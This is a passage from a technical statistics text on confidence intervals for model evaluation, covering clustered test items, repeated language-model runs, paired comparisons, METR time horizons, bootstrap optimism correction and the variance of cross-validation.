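In Hong and colleagues' real example, a classifier identifies activities such as walking and sitting from smartphone sensor data. The test data come from 25 people with several hundred measurements each, and macro-F1 (the average of the per-activity F1 scores) is 0.774. Treating the measurements as independent gives a standard error of 0.004 and an interval of 0.765 to 0.782, which lies above the target of 0.755. Clustering them by person gives a standard error of 0.020 and an interval of 0.734 to 0.814, which includes the target. Hong and colleagues chose the target to suit a small dataset,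 so the change in conclusion is only an illustration, but the fivefold difference in standard errors doesn't depend on the target. With only 25 people, even 0.020 may be slightly too small.

### Cluster and hierarchical bootstraps

The cluster bootstrap draws whole clusters with replacement and keeps all their items. For 100 passages with five questions each, a resample contains 100 passages, some more than once. The hierarchical bootstrap adds a second stage, drawing items with replacement within each chosen cluster.

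Anglin compared the two in simulations with 5 to 50 people, a true score of 0.9 and an intraclass correlation of about 0.11. With about 30 texts per person, the design effect is 4.2, so an unadjusted interval is too short by a factor of √4.2 and should cover the true score 66% of the time. The unadjusted Agresti–Coull interval had about 65% coverage. With about three texts per person, the design effect is only 1.2, and the ordinary bootstrap had about 92% coverage.

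With 20 people and about 30 texts per person, coverage was 91.7% for the cluster bootstrap and 94.7% for the hierarchical bootstrap, both using the pseudo-counts described in the previous section. With about three texts per person, coverage was close to 95% for the cluster bootstrap and consistently above 95% for the hierarchical bootstrap. Anglin therefore recommends the cluster bootstrap for small clusters and the hierarchical bootstrap for larger ones.

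The hierarchical bootstrap's good result with 20 people is partly luck, because two errors nearly cancel. A person's average over 30 texts already contains the chance variation of those texts, and the second stage adds most of it again. In Anglin's population, this lengthens the interval by about 10%. But a cluster bootstrap with only 20 people gives an interval that is about 10% too short, because it slightly underestimates the variance and ignores the uncertainty in that estimate. With 200 people, the cluster bootstrap's interval would be only 1% too short, but the second stage would still add 10%. With three texts per person, the second stage adds about 22%, which explains the overcoverage.

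For a proportion, Anglin divides the sample size by the design effect, multiplies the result by (1.96/t)² as a small-sample correction, and uses the product as n in the Wilson or Agresti–Coull formula. Here t is the 97.5% quantile of Student's distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of clusters. With 20 people and 30 texts each, the corrected Agresti–Coull interval covered the true proportion 94.7% of the time, compared with 93.0% without the t correction. For the model with 400 correct answers to 500 questions on 100 passages, the method reduces n from 500 to 222, which widens the Wilson interval from 0.763–0.833 to 0.742–0.847.

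### New items or new runs

If a tester runs a language model K times on each of n items and averages everything, the variance of the score is

(V_items + V_runs/K)/n.

V_items is the variance of the items' true success rates, and V_runs is the average of p(1 − p), where p is an item's true success rate. Adding items reduces both terms of the variance, while adding runs per item reduces only the term containing V_runs.

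This formula is for generalized accuracy, where the items are a sample. For benchmark accuracy the items are fixed, so the variance is only V_runs/(nK).

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 language models five times on 99 programming problems. Treating the 495 results for one model as independent gave an interval of the wrong length for either purpose. It was typically about half as long as it should be for new problems and twice as long as necessary for the fixed benchmark. They checked coverage on 1,000 simulated datasets modelled on one of the systems, Qwen-Plus:

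| Method | Length | Coverage for new problems | Coverage for the 99 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all 495 runs as independent | 8.4 points | 66.6% | 100% |
| Resample problems, keep their runs | 16.9 points | 94.7% | 100% |
| Resample problems, then runs | 17.3 points | 95.6% | 100% |
| Keep problems, resample runs | 3.6 points | 31.8% | 89.7% |
| Keep problems, estimate V_runs by formula | 4.1 points | 34.7% | 93.6% |

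For new problems, the tester should resample problems and keep each one's runs together. For the fixed benchmark, they should keep every problem and resample only its runs, but this interval is too short when there are few runs. With K runs per problem, its length is √((K − 1)/K) times what it should be, so it is 11% too short with five runs. The formula in the last row corrects this by multiplying each problem's estimated p(1 − p) by K/(K − 1). With a single run per problem, neither resampling runs nor the formula can estimate the run-to-run variation.

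*CodeLift* (2026), on training software-engineering agents, makes eight attempts at each software issue and computes confidence intervals by resampling only the issues. The paper describes these intervals as measuring variation across issues with the sampled attempts held fixed. But they also allow for new attempts at new issues, because each issue's average already contains the chance variation of its eight attempts. They don't cover randomness from retraining.

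Zhou and colleagues calculate that even unlimited runs would shorten the confidence interval for performance on new problems by only 14% for the typical model and 23% at most. The gain is small because about 80% of the problems were passed on all five runs or failed on all five, which left little variation to average away. Repetition helps more in Miller's example of a benchmark whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, where two runs cut the variance by a third and unlimited runs cut it by two thirds. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3, which makes outputs fairly predictable, so repetition would probably help more at higher temperatures.

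The best number of runs per problem also depends on how much a new problem costs relative to a model's answer. If new problems are free, one run each on as many problems as possible gives the most precise score. On the programming benchmark, a second run starts to make sense once a problem costs several times as much as an answer, and five runs are best when it costs roughly 70 to 90 times as much.

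Lowering the temperature to remove randomness is a poor substitute for more runs. In another of Miller's examples, a model answers true/false questions with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero it always gives its more likely answer, so every success rate becomes 0 or 1. The variance of a single answer's score is 1/4 at either temperature. Averaging over many runs can bring it down to nearly 1/12 at the original temperature, but has no effect at temperature zero. Lowering the temperature can also change the estimand. If the success rates are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, expected accuracy rises from 2/3 to 3/4 at temperature zero.

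### Few runs and nonlinear targets

Some evaluations measure something other than the average success rate, such as the share of problems that a model solves at least half the time. The obvious method is to substitute each problem's observed success rate for its unknown true rate and then bootstrap by resampling problems, but this can fail completely when there are few runs per problem.

Suppose we want to estimate the share of problems that a model has a more than 50% chance of solving. If it has a 40% chance of solving each of 1,000 problems, the true share is zero. But with five runs per problem, it will solve about 32% of them three or more times by luck, so the estimate will be about 0.32, with a bootstrap interval of roughly 0.29 to 0.35. Adding problems narrows the interval but leaves it centred on 0.32. Only more runs per problem reduce the bias. The average success rate isn't biased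 in this way, because the errors in the observed rates cancel on average.

*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) tested this plug-in bootstrap on a fixed set of problems. The main target gives full credit to every problem with a success rate above a small threshold, such as 1%, and proportional credit below it. This is close to the share of problems a model would solve in 100 attempts. The bootstrap intervals clearly undercovered in 41 of 135 simulated settings.

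Ye also sampled runs from stored results for several models on two mathematics benchmarks, with 10,000 attempts per problem. The bootstrap's lowest coverage was 0% with 32 runs per problem, 2% with 128 and 70% with 512. Each figure comes from at most 100 repetitions, so the 70% is imprecise, but sampling error can't explain why the other two are so low.

The failure occurs with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average, there is a 53% chance that it never succeeds in 128 attempts, and the plug-in estimate of pass@k for that problem is then zero. Yet the model would have a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts.

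If k is no larger than the number of runs, there is an unbiased estimate. With c successes in K runs, it is one minus the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain no success:

1 − C(K − c, k)/C(K, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a. *CodeLift* uses this for up to eight attempts. Averaging it over problems gives a score that the tester can bootstrap in the usual way, with the problems as the unit if the target is new problems.

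For larger k, the data may support only a lower bound. Ye computes the range of the target over every distribution of success rates compatible with the observed counts. For one small reasoning model with 128 runs on each of 1,060 mathematics problems, the interval for pass@1024 is 0.885 to 1.000, while the plug-in bootstrap gives 0.871 to 0.909. Ye's intervals have guaranteed coverage but are very conservative. In simulations, the underlying constraints failed at most 0.2% of the time, although the method allows 5%.

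### Comparing two models on the same items

Two models scored on the same questions also have dependent results, but here the dependence helps. Suppose models A and B answer the same 500 independent questions:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| A wrong | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Total | 385 | 115 | 500 |

Their accuracies are 0.80 and 0.77. If each model had answered its own separate set of 500 questions, the variances would add, and the standard error of the difference would be

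√((0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23)/500) = 0.0260.

With shared questions, the tester can instead subtract B's score from A's on each question. The result is 1 for the 40 questions that only A got right, −1 for the 25 that only B got right, and 0 for the other 435. These differences average 0.03, and their squares average 65/500 = 0.13, so the standard error is

√((0.13 − 0.03²)/500) = 0.0161.

The paired interval runs from −0.002 to 0.062, compared with −0.021 to 0.081 for the unpaired one. An unpaired test would need about 1,300 questions per model to be as precise. Pairing helps because the models tend to score poorly on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.62 between their scores, and subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question cancels the effect of this shared difficulty. The paired interval still just includes zero, so the evidence that A is better is suggestive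 at most.

The separate intervals for two models can overlap even when the paired interval shows a clear difference. Suppose A alone is right on 45 questions and B alone on 20, with everything else unchanged. The accuracies are now 0.81 and 0.76, with intervals of 0.776 to 0.844 and 0.723 to 0.797. These overlap, but the paired interval for the difference, 0.019 to 0.081, excludes zero.

Requiring the two confidence intervals not to overlap is too strict a test for a difference between the scores. It compares the gap between the scores with the sum of their margins, here 0.072, but the margins of independent scores combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is only 0.051. It also ignores the correlation between the scores, which reduces the margin to 0.031. However, if the intervals don't overlap, the paired interval excludes zero whatever the correlation, because the standard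 error of a difference is never larger than the sum of the two standard errors.

For F1 and other metrics, the tester subtracts B's influence value from A's on each item and squares these differences to estimate the standard error of the difference in scores. The bootstrap version resamples items, keeping both models' predictions for each item together. With clustered items, the tester sums the differences within each cluster before squaring or, for the bootstrap, resamples whole clusters. In the smartphone example, Hong and colleagues compared the classifier with a larger one that scored 0.072 higher. The clustered standard error of the difference was 0.013, smaller than the 0.020 for the classifier's own score but still about three times the value that ignored clustering.

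All of this requires the results for each item. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) compares two runs of an evaluation in which a language model grades the answers. The researchers had to use unpaired intervals because they hadn't kept the grader's verdicts on each question from the first run.

Pairing doesn't guarantee a clear ranking either. Zhou and colleagues resampled the same problems for all 16 models and still couldn't separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard, including the top three models. Their benchmark has only 99 problems. With differences as variable as those between A and B, Miller's sample-size formula gives

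n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.129/0.03², or about 1,130 questions,

for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.03. The 0.84 is the normal quantile for 80%.

### From Miller's formulas to METR's time horizons

Miller's paper is a good starting point for language-model evaluations because its formulas need only the item scores and cluster labels. Miller recommends reporting the number of questions and clusters with each standard error, and paired differences with the separate scores. The formulas are for generalized accuracy and rely on the central limit theorem, which requires a reasonable number of clusters.

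Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for an average score on many questions, but accepts it for complicated estimates or sampling schemes. The time horizons published by METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do on their own, involve both. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR fits a curve in which the probability of success on a task of length t is

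1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists Time Horizon 1.1 as the current version, which keeps the original method but uses a larger set of tasks. According to a March note by METR (2026), the intervals come from a three-stage hierarchical bootstrap that samples families of related tasks, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks. METR recalculates the task weights and refits the curve for each resample.

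The resulting intervals can be very wide. In a January note, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper limit is more than four times the estimate. Short tasks that a model nearly always completes provide little information about the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, so the estimate from each resample depends heavily on the longer tasks in it.

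When METR (2026) released version 1.1 in January, most of the new estimates fell within the earlier intervals. This is reassuring, but it is only weak evidence of good coverage if the two versions share many tasks. The bootstrap also can't detect a mistake in the analysis. Until March 2026, METR's code fitted the curves with a penalty that the described method didn't include, and every resample used the same code.

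METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model, so its published intervals don't give the uncertainty in the difference between two models. A resample with unusually hard long tasks should lower both models' horizons, but separate resampling doesn't capture this correlation. To compare two models, an analyst would need to draw the same families and tasks for both, refit both curves, and take the interval from the ratio of their horizons across resamples.

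## One trained model or a training procedure

Every interval so far has been for a finished model, scored on cases it was not trained on. Many teams, especially in medicine, have only a few hundred cases and want to train on all of them. They then have to estimate performance from the same cases the model learned from, and decide whether the estimate is for that particular model or for the training procedure that produced it.

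### Two estimands

Let T(A, B) be the metric for a model trained on data with distribution A and scored on data with distribution B. P is still the population, and P̂ is now the empirical distribution of the n training cases. The performance of the model in hand is

θ_model = T(P̂, P),

the score this model would get on unlimited new data. The average performance of the training procedure is

θ_proc = E[T(P̂′, P)],

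where P̂′ is a fresh training sample of n cases and the expectation runs over all such samples, and over random seeds if training uses them. The procedure's average is a fixed number, while θ_model depends on which cases happened to be in the training set.

A trained model's error rate can be far from the average for its training procedure. Efron and Tibshirani (1997), in *Improvements on Cross-Validation*, simulated 200 training sets of 14 cases with five predictors. On each set they trained a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new case the label of the closest training case. The true error rate averaged 0.293, with a standard deviation of 0.056 between training sets. The procedure's average error rate is therefore about 0.293, but a single model with an error rate of 0.24 or 0.35 would not be unusual.

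A test on a million new cases would measure the error rate of one such model almost exactly. As an estimate of the procedure's average error rate, the same result would still have a margin of error of 1.96 × 0.056, or about 0.11. Averaging the error rates of ten models trained on independent samples would reduce the standard error from 0.056 to 0.018. Retraining a neural network with ten random seeds on the same data helps less, because it leaves out the variation from drawing different training cases.

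### Optimism and how the bootstrap corrects it

The apparent score, T(P̂, P̂), is the model's score on its own training data. It is usually better than the model's true score, and the difference is called the optimism. Efron's *Estimating the Error Rate of a Prediction Rule* (1983) gives an extreme example, a linear discriminant (a classifier with a flat boundary between two classes) trained on 14 cases with five predictors. Its apparent error rate averaged 0.072 and its true error rate averaged 0.250, so the average optimism was 0.178.

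Efron's correction uses the observed cases as a substitute population:

1. Train on all n cases and compute the apparent score.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample of n cases and repeat the whole training procedure on it.
3. Score the new model on its own resample and on the n original cases. The difference is one replicate of the optimism.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, average the differences, and correct the apparent score by that average.

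This bootstrap retrains the model on each resample, unlike the bootstrap for a frozen model. Efron used 200 resamples. Clinical researchers call the method Harrell's bias correction, after a 1996 paper by Harrell and colleagues, and apply it to AUC and calibration as well as error rates.

In *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models*, Takano and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to data from 2,188 heart-attack patients, 135 of whom died within 30 days. The apparent AUC was 0.819 with 8 predictors and 0.832 with 17. Harrell's correction lowered these to 0.809 and 0.811, so most of the larger model's apparent advantage was optimism.

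The correction can be much too small. In 100 trials of Efron's example with 14 cases and five predictors, the estimated optimism averaged 0.103, while the true optimism averaged 0.184. This happens because step 3 tests the new model on the original cases, most of which were in the resample the model learned from.

### Out-of-bag error and the number 0.632

Each draw misses a given case with probability 1 − 1/n, so all n draws miss it with probability

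(1 − 1/n)ⁿ.

The logarithm of this probability is n × ln(1 − 1/n), which approaches −1 as n grows, so the probability approaches e⁻¹ = 0.368. A bootstrap sample therefore contains about 63.2% of the original cases. The approximation is good even for small datasets, since the exact share is 64.6% for n = 14 and 63.3% for n = 200.

The cases left out of a resample are "out of bag" and can serve as test cases for the model trained on that resample. The out-of-bag error averages each case's loss over the models trained without it, and then averages over cases. Efron and Tibshirani call this the leave-one-out bootstrap. In their 24 simulation experiments, its standard deviation was typically 21% lower than that of leave-one-out cross-validation, which trains on all cases but one and tests on the one left out. The out-of-bag error was also typically about 7% higher, because each model was trained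 on fewer distinct cases than the final model.

The apparent error is too low and the out-of-bag error is somewhat too high, so Efron proposed a mixture of the two, the .632 estimate:

0.368 × apparent error + 0.632 × out-of-bag error.

The weights correct for how far each case is from the data used to train the model. A training case is at distance zero. An out-of-bag case is farther from its resample than a new case would be from the full dataset, by a factor of roughly 1/0.632, because the resample covers the space more thinly. Giving out-of-bag cases a weight of 0.632 makes the average distance about the same as for a new case. If error rises linearly with distance, the average error is about right too.

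Efron admitted that the estimate was weakly motivated and that its success might be a fluke, but it clearly performed best in the 1983 experiments. For the linear discriminant with 14 cases and five predictors, its root mean squared error was 0.112, compared with 0.145 for the optimism bootstrap and 0.147 for cross-validation.

### One nearest neighbour with random labels

None of the 1983 experiments included a classifier that memorizes its training data. Suppose the labels are coin tosses, unrelated to the predictors. Every classifier then has a true error rate of 0.5. One nearest neighbour has a training error of 0, because each training case is its own nearest neighbour. Its out-of-bag error is 0.5 on average, which is correct, but the .632 estimate is

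0.368 × 0 + 0.632 × 0.5 = 0.316.

A useless classifier therefore appears to be right more than two-thirds of the time. Efron and Tibshirani credit the example to a 1984 book by Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone. The straight-line assumption fails here because the error jumps from 0 to 0.5 as soon as a test case is any distance from the training data.

The optimism bootstrap does even worse. With 14 cases, a model trained on a resample correctly labels the 64.6% of cases in the resample and has an error rate of 0.5 on the other 35.4%, so its error on the original cases is about 0.354 × 0.5 = 0.177. Its error on the resample is 0, so the estimated optimism is 0.177. The corrected error rate is also 0.177.

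### The .632+ rule

Efron and Tibshirani's remedy puts more weight on the out-of-bag error when a model overfits badly. It needs a measure of how bad the overfitting could be. The no-information error rate γ is the error the model would have if labels and predictors were unrelated, which the analyst estimates by comparing every prediction with every label. For two classes,

γ = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q,

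where p is the share of cases labelled 1 and q is the share that the model predicts as 1. The relative overfitting rate is

R = (out-of-bag error − apparent error) / (γ − apparent error),

which is 0 when there is no overfitting and 1 when the model does no better than chance on new cases. The weight on the out-of-bag error is

w = 0.632 / (1 − 0.368R),

and the apparent error gets the remaining 1 − w. With R = 0 this is the .632 rule. For the random labels, γ = 0.5 and R = 0.5/0.5 = 1, so w = 1 and the estimate is 0.5.

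*On resampling methods for model assessment in penalized and unpenalized logistic regression* (2021) adapts the .632+ rule to AUC by using 0.5 as the no-information value. If the apparent AUC is 0.95 and the out-of-bag AUC is 0.70, then R = 0.25/0.45 = 0.56 and w = 0.79. The .632+ estimate is then 0.75, and the plain .632 estimate is 0.79.

The table shows how the rules performed for a one-nearest-neighbour classifier with 14 cases and five predictors. The first two columns are for the experiment with an average true error of 0.293, and the next two are for the experiment with random labels. The root mean squared error (RMSE) measures how far each rule's estimates were from the true error of the specific trained model.

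| | Mean, real signal | RMSE | Mean, random labels | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True error | 0.293 | – | 0.500 | – |
| Apparent error | 0 | 0.298 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Optimism bootstrap | 0.107 | 0.194 | 0.172 | 0.331 |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | 0.287 | 0.151 | 0.496 | 0.168 |
| Out-of-bag | 0.303 | 0.122 | 0.491 | 0.132 |
| .632 | 0.192 | 0.129 | 0.310 | 0.207 |
| .632+ | 0.257 | 0.120 | 0.413 | 0.128 |

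With random labels, the .632+ estimate averages 0.413 instead of 0.5. The rule caps the out-of-bag error at γ, which removes overestimates but not underestimates. The cap also averages only 0.464 with 14 cases, because a small sample rarely has exactly half its labels in each class.

Over all 24 experiments, the .632+ rule's RMSE was typically 22% lower than that of leave-one-out cross-validation. This probably overstates its advantage a little, since seven of the experiments had useless predictors, where the cap helps most. *Prediction error estimation*, a comparison of resampling methods for studies that select features from thousands of candidates, also found that .632+ had one of the lowest mean squared errors, but that it was quite biased in small samples with a strong signal. The plain out-of-bag error does nearly as well as .632+ in the table and is simpler to explain.

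### Which estimand the estimates track

Efron and Tibshirani note that none of these rules correlates very well with the performance of the particular model trained on the data, even though they all start from that data. In the nearest-neighbour experiment with a real signal, the published figures imply a correlation of about 0.4 between the out-of-bag error and the trained model's true error.

*Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021) shows that the correlation is zero for linear regression fitted by least squares, with normal noise of constant variance and squared-error loss. The fitted model's true error depends only on its coefficients. Cross-validation and bootstrap estimates of error depend only on the residuals, which are independent of the coefficients given the predictors. If a second team recorded new outcomes for the same predictor values and cross-validated its own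 model, its result would estimate the error of the first team's model just as well as the first team's own result does.

These estimates are therefore closer to the procedure's average. Bates and colleagues explain that when the number of predictors stays fixed as the sample size n grows, the gap between the two estimands shrinks faster than 1/√n, so an interval for one also serves for the other. But when the number of predictors grows in proportion to n, the gap stays comparable to the sampling error.

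### One influence function for training, another for evaluation

Takano and colleagues distinguish the two estimands with two influence functions. The training influence φ_tr(z) is the rate at which the model's true performance changes when training case z gets a little more weight. The evaluation influence φ_ev(z) is the influence function from the earlier sections, where the extra weight goes on a test case and the model stays fixed.

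When the same n cases serve for training and scoring, both effects enter the apparent score. To first order,

- apparent score: T(P̂, P̂) ≈ T(P, P) + average of φ_tr + average of φ_ev
- model in hand: θ_model = T(P̂, P) ≈ T(P, P) + average of φ_tr
- procedure: θ_proc ≈ T(P, P)

The last line has no influence terms because they average zero over fresh training samples. Harrell's correction shifts the apparent score by an amount that is small compared with 1/√n, so the corrected score has the same influence terms as the apparent one. Subtracting each estimand from it gives

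- error for the model in hand ≈ average of φ_ev
- error for the procedure ≈ average of φ_tr + average of φ_ev.

If an unusual training case makes the model better, it raises both the estimate and θ_model, so the effect cancels in the difference between them. The case doesn't change the procedure's average, so its effect remains as an error when the estimate is used for that average.

For the trained model, the first-order variance is therefore the same as if the team had tested it on n separate cases. The heart-attack data are consistent with this. DeLong's interval ignores the training step and is 0.796 to 0.867 for the 17-predictor model. The interval that Takano and colleagues recommend is 0.776 to 0.848. It is almost the same length but about 0.02 lower because it corrects for optimism.

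The standard error that Efron and Tibshirani derived for the out-of-bag error includes both kinds of influence. One term is each case's own average loss, and the other measures how the error changes with the number of times the case appears in the resample. The standard error therefore suits the training procedure's average error. On one training set of 20 cases it was 0.100, and the actual standard deviation was 0.110. The .632+ estimate has no such formula, because the apparent error jumps whenever a prediction flips. Efron and Tibshirani instead rescale the out-of-bag standard error by the ratio of the two estimates, and *Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error* (2024) builds a normal interval from the result.

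### Four bootstraps for two estimands

Noma and colleagues proposed two bootstrap intervals for optimism-corrected scores in *Confidence intervals of prediction accuracy measures for multivariable prediction models* (2020). The two-stage bootstrap repeats the whole calculation on each resample, including an inner bootstrap to estimate the optimism. The location-shifted bootstrap computes only the apparent score of each resample, without the inner bootstrap, and shifts all these scores by the optimism estimated from the original data.

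Takano and colleagues add two more bootstrap methods. In the nested error bootstrap, the analyst trains a model on each resample, computes its corrected score with an inner bootstrap, and subtracts the score the same model gets on the original cases, which stand in for the population. Each replicate is based on this difference, which is the error in the corrected score. The optimism error bootstrap approximates this without the inner bootstrap by assuming that the optimism correction is the same in every resample.

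Write P* for the empirical distribution of a resample and C for the corrected score. Each interval is the middle 95% of these replicates:

| Method | Replicate | Inner bootstrap | Influence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | C(P*) | Yes | Training and evaluation |
| Location-shifted | C(P̂) + T(P*, P*) − T(P̂, P̂) | No | Training and evaluation |
| Nested error | C(P̂) − [C(P*) − T(P*, P̂)] | Yes | Evaluation |
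| Optimism error | T(P̂, P̂) − T(P*, P*) + T(P*, P̂) | No | Evaluation |

Subtracting T(P*, P̂), the "true" performance of the model trained on the resample, removes the effect of having trained on a different sample. The two-stage and location-shifted replicates lack this term, so they still vary with the training data, as they should for the procedure's average. With 1,000 outer and 100 inner resamples, a nested method fits more than 100,000 models, while a one-level method fits about 1,000.

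For some metrics, the choice hardly matters in large samples. Logistic regression fitted by maximum likelihood minimizes log loss, so a small change in its coefficients has no first-order effect on log loss, and φ_tr is zero. φ_tr is also zero for AUC and the Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities) if the model has the right form and, for AUC, some smoothness conditions hold. In the heart-attack data, the four intervals for the 17-predictor model's AUC start between 0.776 and 0.785 and end between 0.845 and 0.856.

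### The collapse for calibration

The calibration slope shows whether predicted risks are too extreme. To compute it, the analyst fits a logistic regression of the outcomes in new data on the model's predicted log-odds. A slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means that high predictions are too high and low predictions are too low, which is a common result of overfitting.

On its own training data, an unpenalized logistic regression always has a slope of exactly 1, because the equations that define its coefficients force it. So T(A, A) = 1 for every dataset A. A quantity that never changes has a derivative of zero, and therefore

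φ_tr + φ_ev = 0.

The first-order error vanishes for the procedure's average but not for the model in hand. The apparent slope is 1 in every resample, so the location-shifted interval has zero length. The two-stage interval is slightly longer, partly because the inner bootstrap adds simulation noise.

For the 17-predictor heart-attack model, the corrected slope is 0.901 and the intervals are:

| Method | 95% interval for the calibration slope |
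|---|---|
| Nested error | 0.755 to 1.053 |
| Optimism error | 0.763 to 1.053 |
| Two-stage | 0.877 to 0.924 |
| Location-shifted | 0.901 to 0.901 |

A doctor who applied the two-stage interval to this model would conclude that its predictions are certainly too extreme, which the data don't support. Models trained this way have a slope of roughly 0.9 on average, but this one could easily be well calibrated.

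Takano and colleagues measured coverage of θ_model in 70 simulated scenarios with 1,000 datasets each. They varied the number of events (such as deaths) per predictor from 1 to 40. At 40 events per predictor, where the synthetic scenarios had 2,560 cases, coverage of the calibration slope and intercept was 93.3% to 95.5% for the nested error bootstrap and 89.9% to 95.3% for the optimism error bootstrap. Coverage for the two-stage method was about 15% to 20% and generally fell as the samples grew. Coverage for the location-shifted method was close to zero at 3 or more events per predictor.

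For AUC, the Brier score and log loss, all four methods gave similar results with enough data. With few events per predictor, the nested error bootstrap generally had coverage closest to 95%, while the optimism error bootstrap can give intervals that are too short. In the baseline scenario, the optimism error bootstrap's AUC interval was 16% shorter than the nested one at 5 events per predictor and 3.5% shorter at 40.

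The two-stage bootstrap's calibration intervals had close to 95% coverage with a single inner resample, but worse coverage with more. The noise from one inner resample happens to have the same first-order variance as the variation that the method leaves out, and averaging over more resamples removes that noise. An analyst who tested the method with one inner resample to save computing time could therefore approve it, then make its intervals worse by adding resamples.

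In 2025, Harrell published online another interval that uses the same two scores per resample as the optimism error bootstrap and includes a tuning constant. Harrell set the constant to 1.25 after simulations with 200 cases and 15 predictors. Takano and colleagues show that, for calibration in large samples, a constant of 1.25 gives about 98.6% coverage and a constant of 1 gives 95%.

The simulations did not measure how often the two-stage interval covers θ_proc, the quantity it suits. The theory assumes a fixed number of predictors and no penalty, tuning or variable selection, so it offers little guidance for a neural network with more parameters than training cases. Takano and colleagues did not test the .632 or .632+ estimates.

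### Choosing the estimand

A hospital deciding whether to use a particular model needs θ_model, because its patients will get predictions from that model. A researcher who claims that one training method is better than another needs θ_proc, because a method may do well on a single training set by chance. A company that retrains its spam filter every month also needs θ_proc if it wants to know how well the next filter is likely to perform.

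The main objection to θ_model is that, without separate test cases, the available estimates track it only weakly. Bates and colleagues also point out that in the linear model the interval for θ_model has to be longer than the one for the average. The objections to θ_proc are that nobody deploys an average model and that the average hides how much models differ. This target also applies only to training sets of the same size and requires a procedure that a computer can repeat from start to finish. If an analyst dropped two predictors after looking at a plot, each resample has to repeat that decision somehow, or the corrected score will still be too optimistic.

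A team with enough cases should hold some out to test the finished model. This removes the optimism, and the earlier methods apply directly, provided that nobody used those cases to choose between configurations. Many teams then retrain on all their data before deployment. The interval still applies to the model they tested, but the deployed model is a different result of the same training procedure. Bates and colleagues found that for linear regression, retraining makes the interval slightly too short for the deployed model, but they do not consider this a practical concern.

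## Confidence intervals for cross-validated scores

Cross-validation lets a team with only 200 labelled messages use all of them for both training and testing. In the 10-fold version, the team divides the messages at random into ten folds of 20, trains a filter on nine folds and scores it on the remaining one. The team repeats this until every fold has been the test set once. Each message then has a score from a filter that did not train on it, and the cross-validated accuracy is the average of the 200 scores.

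If that average is 0.9, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.0212, the same as for one frozen filter tested on 200 new messages. This naive standard error can be too small because it assumes that the 200 scores are independent, which they are not.

### Why the scores are dependent

The same filter scores all 20 messages in a fold, so if that filter happens to be poor, all 20 scores tend to be worse. The filters for different folds have very similar training data, because any two of the ten training sets share eight folds. Each message is also used once for testing and nine times for training.

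Bengio and Grandvalet showed that three numbers describe all of this dependence. They are the variance a₁ of a single loss, the covariance a₂ of two losses in the same fold, and the covariance a₃ of two losses in different folds. With K folds, the variance of the cross-validated score is

(1/n)a₁ + ((n/K − 1)/n)a₂ + ((n − n/K)/n)a₃.

For 200 messages and ten folds, the full variance is 0.005a₁ + 0.095a₂ + 0.9a₃, and the naive formula keeps only the first term. Because a₃ has such a large weight, even a tiny covariance between folds matters. A correlation of 0.005 between every pair of losses would nearly double the variance and raise the standard error from 0.021 to 0.030. Bates and colleagues note that a₂ and a₃ are usually positive. In one of their simulations with 90 cases and 1,000 predictors, the naive variance was too small by a factor of 2.65, which implies an average correlation between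 losses of about 0.02.

### No unbiased variance estimate from one run

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator that uses the losses from a single run is unbiased for the variance under every distribution. We therefore can't estimate both a₂ and a₃ from those losses without bias.

The reason is easiest to see for estimators built from squares and products of the losses. Let μ be the expected loss. The expectation is a₁ + μ² for the square of a loss, a₂ + μ² for the product of two losses in the same fold, and a₃ + μ² for the product of two losses in different folds. To match the variance formula, the estimator has to weight these terms as the formula does, and those weights add up to 1. Its expectation is therefore the correct variance plus μ². Removing μ² would require weights that add up to zero, which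 would not match the formula.

We can't tell from one run of cross-validation whether all the losses are high because the true error is high or because the shared training data pushed them up together. In the 2003 conference version, Bengio and Grandvalet also warned that naive estimators may grossly underestimate the variance, and they confirmed this in experiments.

The theorem still leaves several options. An estimator can be biased in small samples and yet converge to the right value for well-behaved learning algorithms. The analyst can also train more models than a single run requires. A third option is to change the estimand to

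θ_folds = the average true score of the K models trained during cross-validation.

This target depends on the data and the random split, so it is random rather than a fixed population value. It differs from both the performance of the final model, θ_model, and the average for the training procedure, θ_proc. Its advantage is that much of the dependence between scores cancels. If one fold's filter is poor, its 20 scores fall, but its true accuracy falls too. Subtracting each filter's true accuracy from its scores leaves scores from the same fold uncorrelated, and scores from different folds nearly uncorrelated if the learning algorithm is stable.

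### Influence values for cross-validated AUC

LeDell and colleagues chose this random target for AUC. The analyst computes AUC separately in each fold and averages the results. Pooling the scores from all folds before ranking them would compare outputs of different models, which may be on different scales. The analyst then computes each case's usual AUC influence value within that case's fold and gets the standard error from these values as before. If patients have several measurements each, the analyst puts all of a patient's measurements in the same fold and treats the patient as a cluster.

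The proof needs four conditions:

- The number of folds stays fixed as n grows, which excludes leave-one-out cross-validation.
- Each fold keeps a fixed minimum share of the data.
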